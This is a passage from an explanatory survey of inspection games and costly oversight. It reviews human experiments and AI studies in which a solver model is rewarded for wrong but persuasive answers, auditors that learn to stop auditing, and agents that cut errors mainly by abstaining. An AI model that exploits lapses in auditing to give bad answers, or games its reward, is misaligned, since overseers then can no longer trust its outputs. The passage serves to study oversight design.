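In a mixed equilibrium, a heavier penalty on the robot makes the supervisor check less often and leaves the rate of risky plans unchanged. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the same prediction on 196 people in Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another in each of 30 rounds. A theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could give up 5 points to check whether that person had stolen and received 10 points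 for discovering a theft.

A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high one, so that Rauhut and Junker could separate the effect of the penalty from that of experience. In equilibrium, the probability of theft is the inspector's cost divided by the reward, 5/10. The probability of inspection is the thief's gain divided by the penalty, which is 5/6 for the low penalty and 5/25 for the high one.

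| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted thefts | 50% | 50% |
| Observed thefts | More than predicted | Fewer than predicted |
| Predicted inspections | 83% | 20% |
| Observed inspections | Fewer than predicted | More than predicted |

Inspectors responded to the higher penalty by inspecting less, as the theory predicts, but they cut back less than predicted. Theft also fell, although the theory predicts no change. Using a statistical model, Rauhut and Junker estimated that the higher penalty reduced a person's odds of stealing by about 65%.

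The thieves responded sensibly to the inspectors' behaviour. With a penalty of 25, thieves gain on average only if fewer than 20% of people are inspected, and inspectors exceeded that rate. With a penalty of 6, stealing is profitable up to an inspection rate of 83%, and inspectors stayed below it. The inspectors missed more obvious gains. They gain from inspecting when more than half of people steal, but they inspected too little when theft was common and too much when it was rare.

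Rauhut and Junker attribute these results to limited rationality. They used simulated players to compare errors in learning with errors in deciding, and conclude that people make both. A robot's planner might make neither, but its human supervisor probably would. Doubling the delivery robot's penalty lowers the equilibrium checking rate to 14%. If the supervisor cut back only to 25%, the robot would do best to run the safe plan every time. The supervisor's slowness to adjust would act as an unintended commitment. It would reduce safety if the penalty fell or the robot's saving grew, because the supervisor would be slow to check more.

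People also differed consistently in their readiness to steal. Someone one standard deviation above the average had about three times the average odds of stealing. A mixed strategy that matches the overall theft rate would therefore partly describe differences in people's habits, rather than everyone choosing at random with the same probability.

Penalties can have a different effect if they also change the inspector's payoff. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) used an inspection game to compare fines for people who broke a standard with bonuses for those who complied. Standard theory predicts that in this game fines deter violations and bonuses encourage violations. This can happen if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because fines then make inspection more attractive and bonuses make it less attractive. In the experiment, fines did deter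 violations.

People's behaviour also tends to change gradually where theory predicts a jump. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether earlier inspections had found them complying. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and a simple model of limited rationality explained the difference. The trust boundary is an extreme case of a predicted jump. If the supervised party were a person, crossing the boundary would probably matter less, but checking at a rate slightly above it would not guarantee compliance.

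Other experiments concern inspectors who announce a policy and don't carry it out. Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx (2015), in *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory*, note that an environmental agency may have an incentive to announce high inspection probabilities. *Self-regulation and meta-regulation* models an industry body that oversees its own members and may announce stricter rules than it enforces. In equilibrium, the body leaves all oversight to the government, which is inefficient. Laboratory tests supported the model. The paper's proposed remedy is a modest one in which the government verifies that the body does what it has announced. An organisation with many robots could do the same by comparing each supervisor's log of checks with the announced rate.

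### Working beside defensive, selfish and adaptive robots

People who work beside a robot without supervising it have to decide who goes first. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, studied two simulated arms that share a small workspace. Each arm has to pick up and move its own object. As in Chicken, there are often several equilibria, and they differ in which arm waits.

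They compared three ways of choosing a robot's movements:

- The *defensive* robot uses a maximin strategy, so it often waits until the person has finished.
- The *selfish* robot picks the equilibrium in which it finishes soonest, and relies on the person to keep clear.
- The *adaptive* robot estimates which equilibrium the person is following.

The adaptive robot considers eight options for each arm, including staying still. It calculates how long every pair of options would take and gives any collision an infinite penalty. It then finds the equilibria and discards any that are worse for both sides than another. To choose among the rest, it multiplies two probabilities, one based on a social norm that the arm with the shortest clear path goes first, and the other on how the person has moved so far. The robot carries out part of the chosen movement and then repeats the calculation.

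Bansal and colleagues first paired the robots with simulated people, and then with six real people who controlled the other arm with a gamepad. Each person did six trials with each of the three robots, without knowing how the robots differed. The simulation stopped both arms whenever they were about to collide, and each of these halts counted as a safety stop.

| Robot | With simulated people | With real people |
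|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Fewest safety stops, slowest | Few safety stops, slowest |
| Selfish | Most safety stops, fast | Few safety stops, fast |
| Adaptive | Fewer safety stops than the selfish robot, fast | Most safety stops, fast |

With real people, the two arms took 36.2% longer to finish when the robot was defensive than when it was selfish, although the people finished soonest beside the defensive robot. The adaptive robot caused more collisions than the selfish one, the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues had expected. With only six people, they ran no significance tests, so the differences may be due to chance.

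Their main explanation is that people learned to predict the robots whose behaviour was fixed. Safety stops became less frequent over the six trials with both the defensive and the selfish robot. With the adaptive robot they increased at first, then levelled off, perhaps because person and robot were adjusting to each other. They also suggest that the selfish robot moved faster than people could, so waiting for it was easier.

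The infinite penalty for a collision did not protect the adaptive robot, because its plan avoids a collision only if the person does their part in the same equilibrium. The two drivers at the bridge had the same problem. A fixed rule about who goes first may prevent more collisions than a sophisticated estimate, even when the rule favours the robot. However, people might not accept a robot that always went first, and Bansal and colleagues doubt that this would be desirable outside the laboratory.

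Caution does not have to slow a robot as much as it slowed the defensive arm. In the drone study by Christie and Losey, 24 people walked back and forth to collect blocks for a Lego tower while a drone circled the room. Each person spent five minutes with the drone under each of two planners, both of which prepared for harmful human movements.

With Christie and Losey's own planner, the drone came within half a metre of people less often and still completed at least as many circuits. People also rated it as safer and more attentive. They tended to find it more predictable, though that difference was not significant (p = 0.073). The study suggests that a better worst-case planner can improve safety without sacrificing progress. It doesn't compare caution with selfishness, and participants had no reason to get in the drone's way.

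### Evidence that people exploit caution

A defensive robot waits by design, so even a considerate person would finish sooner beside it. A person exploits the robot only by becoming more aggressive because it gives way. Bansal and colleagues' results show no sign of that, since safety stops with the defensive robot became less frequent as people gained experience, although a stop carried no time penalty.

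Six trials may be too few for people to develop bad habits. Six people are also too few to test Zhang and colleagues' case for occasional aggression, which holds only if more than about a quarter of people exploit a cautious machine. Even if none of the six had exploited the machine, the true share of people who would could plausibly be as high as 39% at the usual 5% significance level.

The pedestrians who forced emergency stops in Soni and Fox's trial came closer to exploitation. But they were testing the operator of a very slow vehicle, and may have acted out of curiosity rather than to save time.

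Supervisors can take advantage of a well-behaved machine too. In the grading study, the fifteen students who kept changing their strategy watched the robot less in order to earn more, until it took the risky plan. They then lost points and could correct their mistake in the next trial, whereas a driver who pushes past a cautious car usually gets no such warning.

A direct test of exploitation would follow two groups through many encounters, one with a machine that always gives way and the other with a machine that sometimes goes ahead. Researchers would need to count how many people in each group became more aggressive and how often they nearly crashed. They could not use average waiting times to distinguish people who simply go first when the machine gives way from people who have learned to force it to stop.

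## Experiments with trained AI agents under costly oversight

Researchers have used software agents to test whether an agent and its overseer can learn to stay safe when every check is costly. Two software agents can play the same game thousands of times as they learn, while a person can sit through only a few dozen trials. The overseer is also software, so it does not get bored or come to trust the agent as a person might.

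### Lava that appears after training

Overman and Bayati tested the Oversight Game in "Lavaland", a 10-by-12 grid with fast dirt corridors and slower grass. They trained an agent to reach a goal along the corridors, froze its policy, and then blocked the corridors with lava in three places. Without oversight, the agent walks through all three patches of lava.

The experiments added a control layer that learned when the agent should ask for oversight, and a simulated human that learned when to give it. If the agent asked and the human oversaw at the same step, the system replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. This overseer recognised danger but did not know how to reach the goal. Both players lost 50 points when the agent entered lava, 0.1 each time the agent asked, 0.1 each time the human oversaw, and 0.05 for every step.

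Over 5,000 rounds of training, each player adjusted its policy to raise the shared reward. Overman and Bayati measured progress in batches of 50 trials in which both players took their most probable action. The violation rate, probably counted per step, fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds. Interventions fell from about 50% of steps to 28.2%. Overman and Bayati show a run that reaches the goal safely, but give no completion rate.

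In that run, the agent first asks for help at the third step, before it reaches any lava, because the corridor ahead leads to lava. A random move onto the grass then opens a safe route.

Fifty trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6% per trial, at the usual 5% significance level. Both players' actions are fixed during the test and only the corrections are random, so in a grid this small a computer could check every possible sequence of corrections and determine for certain whether any ends in lava.

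Overman and Bayati also tried unequal penalties, with the agent losing 0.05 points for each request and the human losing 0.5 for each act of oversight. Violations again reached zero. The agent asked for oversight at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so on at least 8% of steps the agent asked and the human did not oversee. This version is still much easier than the monitoring game, because both players lose 50 points from a violation and the agent gains nothing by entering lava, whereas the delivery robot gains 4.26 points when it runs the risky plan unobserved.

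### Tool-use tasks with a language model as overseer

The other experiment uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 situations in which an AI assistant that can use tools such as email or payment services receives an incomplete request. For example, a user asks the assistant to open a smart lock for tonight's party guests but doesn't say when their access should end. Overman and Bayati had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 turn each situation into a short series of steps, at most three of them risky.

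The researchers then trained two copies of a Qwen3 language model with 30.5 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the overseer. At each step, both read a description of the situation and answered with one word. The agent chose to play or ask, and the overseer chose to trust or oversee.

At a risky step, the task continued safely or stopped if the agent asked and the overseer oversaw. Otherwise, a violation followed with a probability of 0.7 to 0.95 and carried a penalty of 18 to 50 points. Asking and overseeing each subtracted 3 points, and completing the task earned 30.

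For the smart lock, Overman and Bayati calculate an expected reward of −32 if the agent never asks, about −18 if the agent and its overseer coordinate at every step, and about +21 if they coordinate only at the two risky steps. The last figure looks too high because it subtracts 6 points for oversight, although the penalty for asking and overseeing twice is 12, and it seems to leave out the 30% chance that the task stops at the first check. With both corrections, it is between 10.5 and 12.6, still the best of the three. All three figures come from worked examples, and Overman and Bayati did not train agents to follow the first two strategies as baselines.

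The agents were trained on 114 tasks and tested on the other 30, and this was repeated ten times. The average test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky steps | About 85% | 99.4% |
| Overseer oversees at risky steps | About 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Overseer oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

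The models were already cautious at risky steps, partly because their instructions told them to ask or oversee when a request was ambiguous or an action was risky. The larger change was that they stopped intervening unnecessarily.

Overman and Bayati report no violation rate for these tasks, but their figures imply one. In six of the ten runs, the two models coordinated at every risky step. In each of the other four, one model failed to coordinate about 2% of the time, which would fit a single miss in about 50 risky steps. Averaged over all ten runs, these misses would cause one or two violations per 100 tasks, so violations became rare but did not reach zero.

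They also do not report how many tasks the agent completed. Readers cannot infer this from the reward, because handling a task safely can mean abandoning it, as happens 30% of the time at the smart lock's first check.

Whenever the overseer chose to oversee, the simulation guaranteed a safe result, so the overseer never had to judge an action. The experiment tests whether two models can learn when oversight is worth its cost, but not whether an overseer can spot a problem. Coordination was also easier than it would be with a person, since both models started identical and read nearly the same descriptions. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

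### An inspection game between a solver and an auditor

Both players in the Oversight Game want to avoid violations, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin, Braverman and Hazan, first posted in May 2026) studies an agent that may gain from misbehaving. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* decides whether to have an answer checked. Training on human approval may have taught the solver to favour persuasive but wrong answers, and the paper models this as an extra reward, Ω, for a bad answer.

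The solver receives r_A for an answer unless an audit finds it to be bad, in which case it receives the lower amount r_M. If the auditor checks with probability a, and checks are always accurate, the solver expects:

- from a good answer: r_A
- from a bad answer: Ω + (1 − a)r_A + a × r_M

These are equal when a = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

The auditor gains C for catching a bad answer, loses F for auditing a good one, and loses another K on every audit. If the solver gives a bad answer with probability m, the expected payoff is mC − (1 − m)F − K from auditing and zero from not auditing. The auditor is indifferent when m = (F + K)/(C + F).

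Suppose Ω is 1, the gap between r_A and r_M is 4, C is 10, K is 1 and F is 0. The first row below gives the mixed equilibrium, and the other rows show what happens after the rewards change.

| | Answers audited | Bad answers | Bad answers that nobody audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Solver's penalty gap doubled | 12.5% | 10% | 8.75% |
| Auditor's reward for a catch doubled | 25% | 5% | 3.75% |

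The second row shows the same *paradox of penalties* as the monitoring game. A heavier penalty deters the solver at first, but the auditor then finds less to catch, so it audits less often, until the solver misbehaves as often as before.

The political scientist George Tsebelis published this argument in 1990 under the title *Penalty has no impact on crime*. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim the formula as their own, and they note that others have questioned how well it holds in repeated games and with many players. Contrary to Tsebelis's argument, people in Rauhut and Junker's experiment stole less when the penalty was higher. Learning agents may also never reach the mixed equilibrium, because common learning rules can circle around it without settling. For these reasons, Agarwal and colleagues judge their method by what the trained models do.

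### Rewards that change during training

The best outcome for the operator of such a system is a solver that behaves well without audits. Fixed rewards cannot make this stable, because a solver that expects no audits gains Ω by giving a bad answer. If the verdicts are noisy and the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the solver always tries to behave well and the auditor always audits, but every answer then incurs the audit cost.

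Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards as the two models learn, to keep play close to "aligned, not audited". Their controller picks one of eight reward tables, lets both models train under it for a while, and scores the result by the operator's values, under which an uncaught error is the worst outcome. It then favours tables that have scored well recently. In principle, higher rewards for catches can increase auditing when it declines, and heavier penalties can deter the solver when errors increase, but the controller relies on recent scores rather than on these rules.

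They also propose a protocol in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags, plus a hidden random share of the rest. This resembles an inspector's commitment to random checks. With the original rewards in the example, randomly reviewing more than 25% of answers would deter the solver even if the auditor never flagged anything. Their programming experiments do not use this protocol.

### Programming tasks

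The solver and the auditor both began as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model with about 7 billion parameters. Given a task, the solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either abstained or wrote one test that should fail if the program had a bug. The researchers ran the code, so they knew which programs were correct. They trained both agents on 3,609 tasks for 80 rounds, training the solver and then the auditor in each round under the same reward table.

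Agarwal and colleagues call any wrong program that the solver submits a hallucination, and measure the hallucination rate as a share of all samples. On tasks held back from training, the rate fell from 62% to 29%, which is 52% below the best baseline. An earlier version of the paper reported a fall from 64% to 41%, or 32% below the best baseline. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the typical size of the effect is uncertain.

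On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.75%. This was again 32% lower than the 84% rate for a pair of models trained with fixed rewards of 0 and 1.

Most of the improvement came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer every LiveCodeBench task, it failed 85% of them, about the same as the untrained model. Their figures imply that it normally solved about 15% of the tasks, got 57% wrong and declined the remaining 28%. It had learned to decline about a third of the tasks it would have got wrong, but four out of five of the programs it submitted were still wrong.

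The solver chose sensibly when to abstain. When forced to answer held-back tasks on which it would have abstained, it failed 86% of the time, compared with 58% overall. But the comparison on LiveCodeBench favours the new method, because the fixed 0-or-1 rewards gave the solver nothing for abstaining. Under the operator's scoring, which also gives credit for solved tasks, the new method was not the best there.

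An agent can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining if unanswered tasks aren't counted. Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and rewarded it 0.1 for abstaining, a tenth of the reward for a correct program. It abstained on all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks, so it made no errors.

Another baseline kept a single, more detailed reward table throughout. Midway through training, its auditor abstained 99.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little reason to inspect. But the auditor still had many errors to catch, since about 60% of the solver's samples were wrong even at the end.

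Deterrence failed as the theory predicts, but probably because auditing was difficult, not because errors were scarce. The auditor lost nothing by staying silent about a buggy program, but it lost 1 point for a valid test that failed correct code and 2 points for an invalid test, so an auditor that wrote poor tests scored better by staying silent. The solver then earned 0.1 points for an uncaught error, the same as for abstaining, so it had no reason to abstain.

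It is also unclear whether the controller's choices mattered. Over 80 rounds it used each of the eight reward tables between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. The randomness it added to encourage exploration was many times larger than those differences. Switching between the tables at random might have worked just as well, but the main comparisons, which are with fixed rewards and with a solver trained alone, don't test this. The results are therefore better evidence for varying the rewards than for this way of choosing them.

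### Avoiding every violation or reducing errors

In the Oversight Game, Overman and Bayati look for a pair of policies under which no unsafe action can occur. Agarwal and colleagues try to move play from a mixed equilibrium towards one with fewer uncaught errors, but they do not guarantee a particular error rate. Only Overman and Bayati therefore aim for the standard that Zahedi and colleagues set, though their agent shares its overseer's dislike of violations.

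The solver-auditor game has the conflict of interest that makes supervision difficult, but the programming experiment only partly reproduces it. In the theory, the solver could behave well but chooses not to. When the trained solver had to answer every LiveCodeBench task, it failed as often as the untrained model, so its errors on those tasks were mostly due to lack of skill. Its main choice was whether to guess or abstain. A delivery robot can always run the safe plan, so deterring it might be easier than these results suggest.

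Programming tasks also let researchers check whether answers are correct. A comment on *alignment as equilibrium design*, a LessWrong post that presents the solver-auditor paper, points out that without such a check, people are asking for good behaviour that they cannot verify. Whether the agent behaves well then depends on how its training generalises. The LiveCodeBench results give mild cause for concern, because the solver's balance between answering and abstaining suited the training tasks better than the new ones.

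The 30 tasks on which Overman and Bayati tested their language models are also too few to establish very low rates of harm. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes a violation in fewer than one task in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 consecutive tasks without a violation, all typical of real use. Sure safety would require a proof, such as an exhaustive search of Lavaland, or a rule outside the models that enforces oversight at every risky step. Such a rule would be easy to write for the ToolEmu tasks because Claude had already labelled the risky steps, but an assistant working with a real user's email has no such labels.
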